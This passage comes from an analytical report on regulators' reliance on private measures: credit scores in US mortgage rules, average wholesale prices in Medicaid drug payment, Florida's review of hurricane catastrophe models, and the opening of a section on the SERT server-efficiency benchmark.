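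Part of the difficulty was that lenders and investors wanted to see how a new score would have ranked past borrowers before relying on it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of old loans in July 2024. FICO didn't agree to release the equivalent data for FICO 10T until December 2025, and National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) calls the data "long-delayed". Because the plan needed both scores, a delay to one held up the other. FICO kept selling Classic FICO in the meantime, so it had little commercial reason to hurry, though this doesn't show that it stalled.

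FHFA avoided the problem on 8 July 2025 by introducing the two models separately. It announced that lenders would be able to choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0, with FICO 10T to follow, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not change their selling guides until 22 April 2026, eight years after the statute. About 50 lenders took part in the limited rollout, and VantageScore 4.0 was used for more than 9 per cent of the mortgages that the two companies securitised from May to August. On 9 September the companies opened the option to every approved lender, and lenders took it up quickly. That month 37 per cent of conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter carried a VantageScore, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because many applications never become loans.

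FICO 10T is further behind. Under FHFA's November 2026 timetable, pilot lenders are due to deliver the first loans in December 2027, with a limited rollout in April 2028 and broad use in September 2028. The agency warns that these dates may change. It expects to retire Classic FICO eventually but has set no date.

### Comparisons of the old and new scores

FHFA says that both new models are more accurate than Classic FICO. Accuracy here mostly means ranking borrowers correctly by risk. If one borrower later defaulted and another did not, a more accurate model is more likely to have given the defaulter the lower score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran the tests themselves. In its summary, FHFA reports that both models exceeded the required thresholds but does not say by how much.

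Most of the other published figures come from the sellers. FICO claims that lenders using 10T could approve 5 per cent more mortgages without adding risk, and DS News reports FICO's estimate that the model could cut mortgage defaults by 17 per cent. Both figures probably reflect the same improvement, since a lender that ranks applicants more accurately can either approve more people at the same risk or approve the same number at lower risk. VantageScore says that its model is the most predictive for mortgages, and cites research by analysts at Bank of America.

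Outsiders have been able to test such claims properly only since July 2026, when the first historical 10T scores came out. They can now compare all three scores on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, but they still can't run the formulas. The data also leave out people who never got such a loan, often because of a low Classic FICO score. This will make Classic FICO look somewhat worse than it is, because the applicants it ranked lowest had already been screened out. The data can't show how many of those applicants would have repaid, which is what anyone hoping to widen access to mortgages most needs to know.

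### The price of a required score

FICO's price rose steeply while the timetable slipped. According to PYMNTS's *FICO's Mortgage Pricing Targeted in Senator's Investigation*, Hawley wrote that FICO's wholesale charge for each mortgage score was $0.60 about five years before his letter, $4.95 in 2025 and $10 in 2026. He said the last increase was for an "identical product". A couple who apply together need six scores, so the wholesale cost of scoring them once rose from $3.60 to $60, which FICO collects whether or not they get the loan. FHFA's director, William Pulte, has claimed an increase of 1,800 per cent since 2020, but Hawley's figures give an increase of about 1,570 per cent.

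Equifax will charge $1 for VantageScore 4.0 through 2027 (Nunes, 2026, *Equifax holds $1 VantageScore 4.0 price through 2027*). FICO has responded with separate deals for individual customers. Lenders and brokers in its Preferred Program will pay no more per score in 2027 and will get 10T bundled with Classic FICO. FICO's chief executive declined to say whether average prices would rise or fall, and said the company would disclose less about its individual pricing programmes (Zacks Equity Research, *FICO Q4'26 Earnings Call Highlights Pricing Uncertainty for FY27*). Competition may therefore lower the price for many lenders but make prices harder for anyone else to track.

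### Can lenders pick the more lenient score?

The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade body, has long argued for competition because it will lower costs, as MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* explains. The record on price supports that view. When the rules require one company's product, its customers can't switch to a competitor when the price rises.

An advantage of requiring a single score is that a 700 indicates roughly the same risk on every loan. Investors can compare this year's pool with one from 2015, and lenders can't improve a borrower's terms by using a different score. VantageScore uses the same 300-to-850 scale as Classic FICO, but people who score 700 on it may default more or less often than people who score 700 on Classic FICO. Fannie Mae at first allowed for this by treating a VantageScore as if it were 20 points lower. Under its fee grid of 9 September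 2026, a borrower needed a VantageScore of 720 to pay the same fee as a borrower with a Classic FICO score of 700.

That adjustment lasted three weeks. On 30 September the two companies aligned their fees and moved VantageScore onto the existing Classic FICO grid, according to Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications*. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, had already described borrowers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. On the $400,000 loan in the table, the fee for a score of 642 is $9,000. The fee for a VantageScore of 708 would have been $7,000 under the earlier grid and is $5,500 under the Classic FICO grid, which is $3,500 less than the fee for the 642. Replacing six $10 scores with six $1 scores saves $54, so a lender trying to win customers has much more reason to look for the higher score than for the cheaper one.

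The two scores can differ in either direction. Ali Ault, a loan originator quoted by Once, says that people with long credit histories, including her, tend to score lower on VantageScore. But a lender that can choose between the scores for each loan can use the higher one, so differences in either direction reduce fees. Suppose two equally good models each give a borrower's true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors are independent, the higher score is on average 20/√π, or about 11 points, too high. That is over half the width of a typical fee band, and the borrowers are no safer than before. Both models use the same credit files, so their errors will be partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the higher score is on average about 8 points too high. Bond issuers who shop among rating agencies benefit in much the same way.

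Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require lenders to use the same credit score model for every borrower on a loan, but lenders can choose a different model for the next loan. FHFA has promised to develop "risk mitigants, as appropriate". The lender letter of September 2026 does not prohibit lenders from looking at both scores before choosing, and the executive's example suggests that they do.

From January 2027, the FHA has a stricter rule for its own loans. The lender takes the middle of three scores within each model. If it submits more than one model, the lowest result counts, according to Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026). However, the lender is free to submit just one model and may switch to another when it rescores an application, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*. The rule therefore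 mainly penalises lenders who volunteer a second score. FHFA's abandoned 2022 plan would have worked better here because it required both scores on every loan, so lenders could not have chosen between them, though they would have had to pay for both.

Soon after the fees changed, Rocket Mortgage, another large lender, announced that it would use VantageScore by default on eligible loans it makes directly to consumers. Protos' *Bill Pulte's tweet cost FICO shareholders $4 billion* reports Rocket's claim that applicants would save an average of $1,600 at closing. Cheaper scores can't explain that much, so most of the saving presumably comes from lower fees. Rescoring a group of borrowers doesn't make the group less likely to default, so if Rocket's figure holds across its customers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will collect less money for the same risk. They can justify that if the old fees were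 too high. Otherwise they will have to accept less protection against losses or raise fees for everyone, including borrowers whose lenders never compared scores.

### Who owns the alternative

The three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, own VantageScore. FICO calls itself the only independent provider, and it is independent of the bureaus, but it also has its own product to sell. The bureaus supply the credit files for both companies' scores, and lenders must still buy a report from all three. A bureau could therefore sell its score for $1 and recover the money by charging more for the report. Pulte has accused the bureaus of "cartel-like" behaviour and said in September 2026 that he was seriously considering requiring two reports instead of three, but had not made it a rule.

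FICO is trying to reduce its dependence on the bureaus by licensing scores directly to the resellers that supply lenders. Its agreements cover about 73 per cent of resellers' mortgage volume, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have not yet approved scores that resellers calculate themselves. Because they accept particular versions of a model, neither FICO nor the bureaus can change what the rules require by releasing a new formula, but approval does not set a version's price.

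## List prices in Medicaid drug payment

Under Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, states paid pharmacies by a formula that started from a privately published list of prices. When the publisher raised the listed price of a drug, public spending on that drug rose as well.

The states run Medicaid and share its cost with the federal government. When a pharmacy fills a prescription, the state pays for the drug itself (the "ingredient cost") and adds a dispensing fee. Federal regulations long capped the payment at the lower of the pharmacy's usual charge to the public or the dispensing fee plus the state's estimate of what the pharmacy had paid for the drug. States could choose how to estimate this, and most subtracted between 4 and 15 per cent from the "average wholesale price" (AWP), according to HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the federal health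 department. Medicaid's drug spending reached $41 billion in 2005, so an error of 1 per cent across the board would have cost about $410 million a year.

### How publishers arrived at the figure

The average wholesale price (AWP) was usually a marked-up list price, not an average of what wholesalers charged. According to *National Association of Chain Drug Stores v. New England Carpenters*, a September 2009 ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, publishers such as First DataBank and Medi-Span usually calculated it by multiplying the manufacturer's list price to wholesalers by 1.2 or 1.25, depending on the drug. That list price is called the "wholesale acquisition cost", although manufacturers sometimes give wholesalers discounts off it. The publishers normally got their figures from manufacturers or wholesalers, and the calculation did not use the prices pharmacies had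 paid.

States deducted a percentage from a drug's published average wholesale price (AWP) to approximate what pharmacies paid for it, but the deductions were too small. In August 2001 the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General estimated that pharmacies bought brand-name drugs at an average of 21.8 per cent below AWP. At that discount, a drug with an AWP of $100 cost a pharmacy $78.20, while a state that deducted 15 per cent paid $85 and one that deducted 4 per cent paid $96. Some of the difference may have made up for low dispensing fees. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, later told states to check that their dispensing fees were still adequate when they changed what they paid for ingredients.

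### The markup rises from 20 to 25 per cent

In June 2005 health plans and consumers sued First DataBank and McKesson, a large drug wholesaler. They alleged that the companies had secretly agreed to raise the markup on more than 1,400 products, covering about 400 brands, from 20 to 25 per cent, starting in August 2001. The table shows the effect when a pharmacy buys a drug at its list price of $100 and the state reimburses it at 15 per cent below AWP.

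| | 20% markup | 25% markup |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's cost | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Published AWP | $120.00 | $125.00 |
| State's payment, before the dispensing fee | $102.00 | $106.25 |
| Pharmacy's margin | $2.00 | $6.25 |

The published price rises by only 4.2 per cent, but the pharmacy's margin triples with no change in its costs. To keep paying $102, the state would have had to notice the change and increase its deduction from 15 to 18.4 per cent. Comparing First DataBank's list with Medi-Span's wouldn't have revealed it, because Medi-Span based its AWPs on First DataBank's.

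The extra money went to pharmacies, which were McKesson's customers. When the federal government settled its own claims in 2012, the US attorney in New Jersey accused McKesson of inflating payments to retailers to win more business. The First Circuit noted that McKesson also owned pharmacy-related businesses.

Both defendants settled, so no court decided whether they had conspired. First DataBank denied any wrongdoing and said it was settling to avoid the cost of further litigation, according to Drug Store News' *First DataBank settles lawsuit for $1 million*. The First Circuit called the fraud "alleged" and said the merits of the claim were not central to the appeal, but it treated the inflated prices as fact. It wrote that most of them took effect in 2001 and that one could hardly deny that many pharmacies had received unexpected extra revenue.

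### The settlements

A settlement proposed in October 2006 would have required First DataBank to cut the markup to 20 per cent on every product with a higher one, over 8,000 product codes, and to stop publishing average wholesale prices within two years. The district court rejected this version in January 2008. In March 2009 it approved a version that covered only the 1,400 or so products in the complaint and let First DataBank keep publishing the prices. First DataBank paid $2.1 million, and Medi-Span, which faced a claim of negligence rather than fraud, paid $600,000.

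McKesson paid far more, settling with the same group of health plans and consumers for $350 million. Judge Patti Saris (2009) approved the settlement in *New England Carpenters Health Benefits Fund v. First DataBank* and awarded $70 million of it to the group's lawyers. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that the inflated prices had cost purchasers $7 billion, so the three companies together paid about 5 per cent of the estimated loss.

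Pharmacies opposed the cut in AWP. They argued that insurers had already bargained for bigger discounts since 2001, so reversing the increase would push payments below market levels. One of their experts claimed that 40 per cent of independent pharmacies would close or nearly close, based on an estimated loss of $50,000 a year each. An opposing expert put the loss of revenue at no more than $18,000 in the first year. The First Circuit let the cut stand. It doubted the pharmacies' calculation, mainly because they assumed that nobody would renegotiate a contract.

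The pharmacies' argument probably applies less to Medicaid. A private insurer can ask for a bigger discount when its contract is renewed, but a state has to amend its Medicaid plan to change its basis for payment. States that were slow to do so would have kept paying the inflated amounts after private insurers had recovered part of theirs.

Separate cases addressed Medicaid's own losses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Corp. Pays U.S. More Than $190 Million*, McKesson paid $187 million plus interest in April 2012 to settle claims over the federal share of Medicaid overpayments, without admitting liability. The settlement left the states to negotiate over their own share. By then, federal and state governments had also recovered more than $2 billion from drug manufacturers accused of reporting inflated AWPs. The problem therefore went well beyond one publisher and one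 wholesaler, since manufacturers were also supplying a figure on which their sales depended.

### First DataBank stops publishing

First DataBank decided to stop publishing average wholesale prices (AWP) by 26 September 2011. Of the 45 states that still used AWP early that year, 20 had no definite plan for replacing First DataBank's figures, according to HHS OIG's *Replacing Average Wholesale Price*. Another 10 planned to get AWP from a different publisher, 12 to use manufacturers' list prices, and 3 to use what pharmacies actually paid. CMS had not yet given the states uniform guidance.

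A state could move to list prices without changing what it paid. If it paid 15 per cent below AWP, and AWP was 20 per cent above list price, it was already paying list price plus 2 per cent (1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02) and could write the new formula to match. A formula based directly on list prices has no publisher's markup for anyone to inflate, so Community Catalyst, a consumer advocacy group, went slightly too far in calling list prices "equally vulnerable and fictitious". But the manufacturer still sets the list price, which need not match any actual sale.

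A few states adopted a better basis for payment on their own. Alabama began paying pharmacies according to their actual costs in September 2010, and Oregon followed in January 2011. But 44 of 51 states (counting the District of Columbia) asked the federal government for a single national benchmark.

CMS announced a monthly survey of pharmacies' costs in *Medicaid Pharmacy-Survey of Retail Prices* (2012) and published the first official results in November 2013. It did not require states to pay "actual acquisition cost" until it issued a rule in February 2016. States had until 1 April 2017 to comply, five and a half years after First DataBank's deadline. The rule came more than 14 years after a 2001 HHS OIG report on brand-name drugs recommended bringing payments closer to pharmacies' costs. HHS OIG's *Drug Pricing and Reimbursement* lists the rule as the response to that report.

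### A public survey of invoices

The federal replacement is the National Average Drug Acquisition Cost (NADAC). Myers and Stauffer, an accounting firm, produces it under contract to CMS. CMS's *Methodology for Calculating the National Average Drug Acquisition Cost (NADAC)* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Each month the contractor draws a random sample of independent and chain pharmacies from all states. It then leaves those pharmacies out of the survey for three months.
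2. It asks them for the previous month's invoices. The calculation uses the product code, unit price, date and quantity of each purchase.
3. It investigates unusual prices, including any at or above AWP, and excludes purchases it can identify as made under 340B, a federal programme that gives discounts to certain hospitals and clinics.
4. It groups equivalent products by active ingredient, strength, form and route of administration, and calculates separate averages for brand-name and generic versions.
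5. CMS publishes the resulting prices in a file that it updates every week.

If pharmacies pay an average of $100 for the drug in the earlier example, the state pays $100 plus a professional dispensing fee, and a publisher's markup no longer affects the payment. A single company cannot easily raise that average, because it would have to alter invoices at many pharmacies. AWP is now used only to flag invoice prices that may be wrong.

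The method and the prices are public. CMS also publishes a weekly comparison that gives the main reason for each change, according to NC Medicaid, North Carolina's programme. The individual invoices are confidential. CMS owns them, and its contract bars Myers and Stauffer from releasing them to anyone else. The government therefore controls both the data and the method, though a lapse in the contract could interrupt the survey. States can run their own surveys instead.

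### What the survey misses

Pharmacies don't have to answer the survey, and only about 500 of every 4,000 surveys come back, or 12.5 per cent, according to *Why You Can't Afford to Ignore the CMS NADAC Survey*, an appeal by the pharmacy group IPC for more pharmacies to take part. A low response rate does little harm if the pharmacies that reply resemble those that don't. But a pharmacy that buys cheaply has a reason not to reply, because its invoices would lower the price Medicaid pays it. Suppose 100 pharmacies pay $8 for a drug and another 100 pay $10, so the true average is $9. If 5 of the first group and 20 of the second reply, the response rate is 12.5 per cent and the survey average is $9.60, nearly 7 per cent too high.

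The consultancy 3 Axis Advisors estimated that Medicaid plans could save $937 million a year if every retail pharmacy reported its prices, according to HMP Global Learning Network. It compared data from the voluntary federal survey with data from Alabama's compulsory one. The amount is uncertain because Capital Rx, which manages drug benefits for health plans, paid for the study, and because pharmacies in Alabama may buy on different terms from those elsewhere. Some saving would be expected, though, if pharmacies with low costs tend not to reply to the federal survey.

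A small and changing sample also makes the results fluctuate. If more high-cost pharmacies respond in one month than in the next, the average for a generic drug can change even though no pharmacy's price has. CMS acknowledged the problem and introduced a temporary measure for generic drugs in December 2024.

Earlier that year CMS had tried a larger sample. In a joint letter, two pharmacy trade associations, NACDS and NCPA (2024), complained that the agency had neither announced nor explained the change, and that CMS could not recall when it had happened when NACDS asked. The associations wanted CMS to take comments first or return to the method it had used before the price file of 17 April 2024 (NCPA, 2024). Pharmacies had money at stake, and a larger sample is normally an improvement. Still, an unannounced change to a public survey can alter payments across the country, as a private publisher's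 new markup can, and a published method is of limited use if it is out of date.

CMS's survey also leaves out discounts that don't appear beside the drug on the invoice. If a wholesaler bills a pharmacy $100 and sends back a $5 rebate at the end of the quarter, the survey records $100. The pharmacy has paid only $95 and keeps the $5, which is more than the $4.25 that the higher AWP markup added in the earlier example. Wholesalers and pharmacies have a reason to prefer rebates to invoice discounts, which would reduce future Medicaid payments.

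The survey excludes mail-order specialty pharmacies, which supply many of the most expensive drugs, so those drugs get a NADAC price only if ordinary pharmacies also buy them. Prices are also somewhat out of date when they appear, because the contractor collects the previous month's invoices and then needs time to check them. *NADAC*, from the biotechnology industry's trade association BIO, raises this delay. Because of it, a pharmacy can lose money for a while after a drug's price rises and gain after it falls.

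### The position in 2026

More than 40 state Medicaid programmes use NADAC in their payment formulas, according to the CMS letter to pharmacies in the sample. JD Supra's *2025*, a review of laws on pharmacy benefit managers (the companies that run drug coverage for insurers), describes states moving from AWP to sources such as NADAC outside Medicaid as well.

NADAC has less direct influence where states pay private managed care plans to cover Medicaid patients. As MACPAC's *Pharmacy Benefit Managers and Medicaid* (2026) explains, those plans typically hire pharmacy benefit managers, some of which make their money by charging a plan more for a drug than they pay the pharmacy. An accurate public figure for the pharmacy's cost can help a state spot that gap but doesn't close it.

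In February 2026 Congress passed new rules for pharmacy benefit managers as part of a spending law. According to Inmar's *The First Real PBM Reform Win and What the Numbers Say*, the rules don't require more pharmacies to answer the survey. A separate bipartisan Senate bill, the *PBM Price Transparency and Accountability Act*, would extend the survey to some non-retail pharmacies and require the health secretary to conduct it. Under the existing statute, CMS "may" hire a vendor to survey prices, so the agency could end the survey while most states still depend on it.

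## Hurricane models in insurance rate approval

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how much disasters such as hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires will cost insurers. In Florida, insurers use hurricane models, most of them private, to justify their proposed premiums to the state's Office of Insurance Regulation, which reviews them. The state can't check estimates of future losses against records, the way a state can check a drug's list price against pharmacies' invoices. Florida therefore sends experts to inspect the private models in confidence, and it has also paid universities to build a model that the state owns.

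### From a storm to an expected loss

The steps below follow the description in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), with the wind calculation set out separately:

1. The model generates thousands of imaginary hurricanes, each with a location, size, intensity and yearly probability, using records of past storms.
2. It calculates the wind speed that each storm would produce at every insured property.
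3. It converts wind speed into damage, using curves that depend on features such as the building's age, materials and roof.
4. It applies the policy's deductible and limits to find what the insurer would pay.

The expected annual loss is the sum of each storm's insured loss multiplied by its yearly probability. Suppose only three types of storm can hit a house worth $300,000 with a $6,000 deductible.

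| Storm | Chance per year | Wind at the house | Damage | Insurer pays | Chance × payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 85 mph | $9,000 | $3,000 | $150 |
| Moderate | 1% | 120 mph | $45,000 | $39,000 | $390 |
| Severe | 0.2% | 160 mph | $180,000 | $174,000 | $348 |

The expected insured loss is $888 a year, and the insurer adds its expenses and profit to get a premium. The severe storm comes once in 500 years on average but accounts for 39 per cent of the expected loss. Deductibles increase severe storms' share of insured losses because the homeowner bears much of the damage from weak ones. Researchers at Florida International University (FIU) found that insurers normally pay 25 to 45 per cent of the losses from a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest kind, and at least 85 per cent of those from a Category 5.

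### Why regulators accepted the models

Before the 1990s, property insurers estimated hurricane risk mainly from 5 to 25 years of past losses. For the house in the example, a 25-year record has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no moderate or severe storm (0.988^25 = 0.74). An insurer with such a record would put the expected loss at roughly $150 a year instead of $888. Past claims also did not reflect changes in what was at risk, such as population growth on the coast, according to *Steps Could Be Taken to Reduce the Public Hurricane Loss Projection Model's ...* (2011) by OPPAGA, the Florida Legislature's research office.

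Hurricane Andrew caused $20 billion in insured losses in August 1992, a record at the time, and eleven property insurers became insolvent as a direct result. Insurers turned to private models, and in 1995 the Florida Legislature declared it state policy to encourage "the most sophisticated actuarial methods" in setting premiums. According to the section of the Florida Statutes titled *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), the Legislature reasoned that reliable projections are necessary to ensure that rates are neither excessive nor inadequate.

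The short record limits the modellers too, because they use it to set the storm probabilities. If the true chance of a severe storm in the example were 0.4 per cent, the expected loss would be $1,236, or 39 per cent higher. But a 25-year record at that house would contain no severe storm 95 per cent of the time at the original probability and 90 per cent of the time at the higher one, so it would be little help in choosing between them. Modellers get better estimates by pooling storms along the whole coast and using meteorology, but the probabilities of the rarest storms still depend partly on judgment. The main argument for using models is that the old method performed so badly.

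### The Commission and its standards

The Legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models are good enough for rate filings. Its 12 unpaid members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, the director of emergency management, several actuaries, and university experts in fields such as meteorology, statistics and structural engineering. One of the actuaries must work for a large home insurer, but no seat is reserved for the companies that sell models. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state body that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, pays the Commission's costs.

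An insurer must use methods that the Commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not "modify or adjust" them. It therefore cannot raise the wind speeds in a model to justify the premium it wants. But insurers can choose among the accepted models, which gives them some of the freedom mortgage lenders have when choosing between credit scores. The statute expressly allows an insurer to average several models' results only in flood filings.

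The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology published its 38 standards for 2025 in *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). They cover the modellers' qualifications, meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations and software. Three are new, including one on the use of artificial intelligence in the model and one on its use in writing the software.

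Vendors can suggest changes to the standards, but the Commission doesn't have to accept them. At its September 2007 meeting, it rejected nearly all of the private companies' suggestions, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007). The rejections suggest that vendors don't write their own rules, though one meeting is weak evidence of the Commission's independence.

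The law requires the Commission to revise its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year. It adopted the current set on 28 October 2025 and gave vendors until 1 November 2026 to say their models were ready. Visits to vendors are due between January and April 2027, and votes on the models between May and July. Acceptance under these standards lasts until 1 November 2029, and insurers may use an accepted model for another 120 days. Standards adopted in October 2025 could therefore still govern new rate filings at the start of March 2030. This cycle is slow compared with software, but major hurricanes are rare enough that two years of new data will seldom change a model much.

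Acceptance applies to one version of a model, so a vendor can update its model at any time but can't change the basis of Florida premiums simply by doing so. If a vendor finds any difference between the accepted version and the one its customers use, it must notify the Commission without delay and report the effect on losses. A difference is in the most serious category if it changes the expected loss in any ZIP code by more than 1 per cent, or changes the estimates for extreme losses by a comparable amount.

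The Commission has had trouble filling its expert seats. As of November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer design. A letter from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) lists the same vacancies in June 2025, so the Commission apparently adopted its latest standards without those experts. It had outside reviewers in all three fields, but they don't vote.

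### Inspecting a model in confidence

Private vendors keep their models' detailed assumptions secret. According to a Florida Senate analysis, if a vendor published everything inside its model, others could replicate the model and the vendor "would lose the entirety of its value". Vendors refused to reveal trade secrets at the Commission's public meetings, where competitors could listen or later obtain the transcript. The Legislature responded in 2005 by exempting these secrets from the state's laws on public records and open meetings.

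The Commission now relies on a group of outside experts called the Professional Team, which had 11 members in November 2025. They work under contract to the state and cover meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. A vendor submits a long document explaining how its model meets each standard. The team reads it, sends a letter listing the issues it wants to discuss, and then visits the vendor's offices.

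During the visit, the reviewers can examine data and code, question the people responsible for each part of the model, and see the confidential material behind the submission. They also have the vendor run the model in front of them, so that the vendor can't secretly recalibrate it to produce attractive results. With a returning vendor, they concentrate on the parts that have changed and a selection of those that haven't.

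To prevent leaks, reviewers must delete secret files and digital notes from their computers and confirm that they have emptied the recycle bin. The vendor reads their workbooks and removes any page that contains a trade secret. State employees keep those pages in a sealed envelope, which they open at the Commission's closed session. The vendor may also remove trade secrets from the team's report before publication.

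At the closed session, the vendor presents its secret material to the Commission. It hands out 18 numbered copies and collects them before anyone leaves the room. The reviewers may not pass trade secrets to Commission members, but they recommend which secret items the vendor should present. The vendor leaves out anything that its contracts with third parties forbid it to disclose. State law requires a recording of the whole session, but the recording is confidential.

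The Commission votes in public, and a model needs a majority on every standard to be accepted. If a model is rejected, the vendor has 30 days to appeal. If the appeal fails, the vendor must wait for the next revision or review of the standards before trying again.

### What an inspection can establish

Confidential inspection works well for finding mistakes in code and logic. Suppose a programmer accidentally subtracts the deductible twice in the example above. The model then shows the insurer paying nothing after a weak storm, $33,000 after a moderate one and $168,000 after a severe one, and the expected loss falls from $888 to $666. Someone who saw only the total could easily mistake the error for a more optimistic assumption about the weather. A reviewer with the code and a few test policies could find it in an afternoon. Reviewers can also check that the program matches its documentation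 and that results change in the expected direction, such as stronger houses suffering less damage in the same wind.

Inspecting a model can't show whether the chance of a severe storm is 0.2 or 0.4 per cent, because both versions would run correctly and experts might find the evidence for either one reasonable. As the Commission says, a vendor can make the error from random sampling negligible by simulating enough storms. But if the storm probabilities are wrong, the result will still be wrong, even after a million simulated years.

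The Commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets the standards adopted to ensure scientifically acceptable projections, and adds that the word can't necessarily mean exact agreement with known facts. A model is "reliable" if repeated runs give statistically similar results without inherent or known bias. The Professional Team verifies information and makes observations but doesn't judge whether a model is appropriate. The Commission reviews each model independently of the others, so two accepted models can give quite different losses for the same house.

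Outsiders can read the final submissions on the Commission's website, including expected losses by ZIP code, but they can't reproduce a particular insurer's rate without the vendor's program and the insurer's policy data. They may also lack some of the most useful evidence, because vendors can withhold as a trade secret the form that compares their model's losses with actual claims at Citizens, an insurer the state set up for people who can't find affordable cover elsewhere. Another form with validation comparisons isn't labeled a trade secret.

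Florida gives policyholders some representation through its consumer advocate, who may receive trade secrets and has a vote on the Commission. But she can't publish what she learns, and the law closes to the public any part of a rate proceeding in which participants discuss a vendor's secrets. A homeowner who objects to a premium must therefore trust the people who have seen the model, much as the public would have to trust the inspectors of a held-out AI test.

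### The model Florida owns

Florida's other check is a public model whose methods anyone can read. Private companies generally gave insurers loss estimates without fully explaining the assumptions behind them, so the Office of Insurance Regulation had difficulty judging proposed premiums. In 2000 the Legislature authorised a public model, and the next year the office hired Florida International University to develop it. The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model began operating in March 2006, and the Commission accepted it in August 2007. It must meet the same standards as private models and has gone through every later round of review, up to the 2023 standards.

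The regulator owns the model and holds the copyright. The university and its partners describe its assumptions, methods and design in technical reports and peer-reviewed papers. Residential insurers can also pay to run their own policies through the model, under a fee schedule in the Florida Administrative Code rule *Public Hurricane Loss Projection Model*.

According to OPPAGA, when an insurer filed for a rate in 2011, the university ran the insurer's policy data through the public model and looked for anomalies in the data and the output. The regulator's staff then compared the results with those of the private model. They requested 62 such analyses in the 2010–11 financial year, although the law didn't require them to use the public model. This comparison can catch problems that a visit to the vendor would miss, because even a sound model gives bad results if the insurer enters the wrong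 roof details or addresses.

The regulator now also uses the public model to test whether insurers could survive a major hurricane. After real storms, it compares the model's estimates with insurers' actual losses. Citizens and the Catastrophe Fund use the model alongside private ones.

Anyone can use the submissions on the Commission's website to compare the public model with its private competitors, for the whole state or a single ZIP code, because each vendor must calculate expected losses for the same statewide set of insured homes. If the public model put the expected loss on the example house at $700, the private estimate of $888 would be 27 per cent higher. The regulator could then ask whether the gap came from the storm probabilities, the wind speeds or the damage curves. It would have good reason to question an insurer that could not explain the gap, although the public model might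 be the one in error.

Agreement between the models is limited evidence that they are accurate, because they all have to meet the same standards and draw on much the same record of Florida hurricanes. If that record contains fewer severe storms than the climate now produces, the public and private models could all underestimate losses.

The public model costs little compared with Florida's expected hurricane losses. In 2010–11 the university spent $723,937 to operate, maintain and update it, and collected $190,160 in fees, which covered only the cost of serving paying users. The Legislature appropriated $1.273 million to enhance the model in 2023–24 and $2.273 million in 2024–25. The larger appropriation is less than 0.05 per cent of the $4.8 billion that the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund estimates as the average annual loss for 2026 on the property included in its calculations. If the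 public model helped the regulator correct a 1 per cent overestimate in premiums across the state, policyholders would save about $48 million a year. Nobody seems to have shown that it does, but even occasional corrections of that size would justify the cost.

The publicly owned model's future is not secure, because it depends on state appropriations. OPPAGA's 2011 review listed ending them as one of the Legislature's options, which would save nearly $600,000 a year. University officials said they might not be able to maintain the model without the money. The number of private insurers paying to use it had fallen from 21 to 12 in a year, so fees were unlikely to replace state funding. In 2025, a Senate bill proposed moving the model to Florida State University. The bill also called for constant updates to give the model the same functions as other accepted models, which suggests that its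 sponsor thought it was falling behind.

### California and Texas

Florida was the only state with a public hurricane model in 2011. OPPAGA interviewed officials in other disaster-prone states, including California and Texas, and some said they asked insurers and private modelling companies for more information instead.

California long barred insurers from using catastrophe models to set most rates, with earthquakes the main exception, until rules adopted in 2024 allowed wider use. Before then, the state largely avoided having to inspect secret models, but insurers had to price wildfire risk from past losses, which have the same weakness as a short hurricane record. Consumer groups have objected to the models' secrecy, and the state has also been planning a public model.

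Texas indirectly uses Florida's inspections. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures homes against wind and hail, uses four private hurricane models in its rate analysis. TWIA's *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2026) reports that the association has not directly verified the models' accuracy. Its actuaries rely on the vendors' documents and submissions to the Florida Commission.

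TWIA publishes more of the models' output than a rate filing would need. Its *2026 rate adequacy analysis* (2026) lists files that include each model's average annual loss by county, its storm events, and a comparison of hurricane frequencies with figures from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Outsiders can therefore question a model's storm frequencies without seeing its code. Florida's review is less useful for checking the rest of a model, because the Commission accepts models only for residential property in Florida and doesn't vouch for their wind speeds or damage estimates on the Texas coast.

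## A server benchmark in energy efficiency rules

Servers are computers that run websites, databases and other services for users elsewhere. The Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) measures how much work a server does for the electricity it uses. The tool is made by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose members include companies that sell servers and processors. According to ENERGY STAR's *How to Measure Server Efficiency with SERT*, the US ENERGY STAR programme, the European Union and Japan's Top Runner programme all use it.

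SERT is the older case that most resembles an AI benchmark, with its own tasks, test harness and scoring rule. It is also much easier to check than a hurricane model, because anyone with a licence, the server and a power meter can repeat a test in a few hours.

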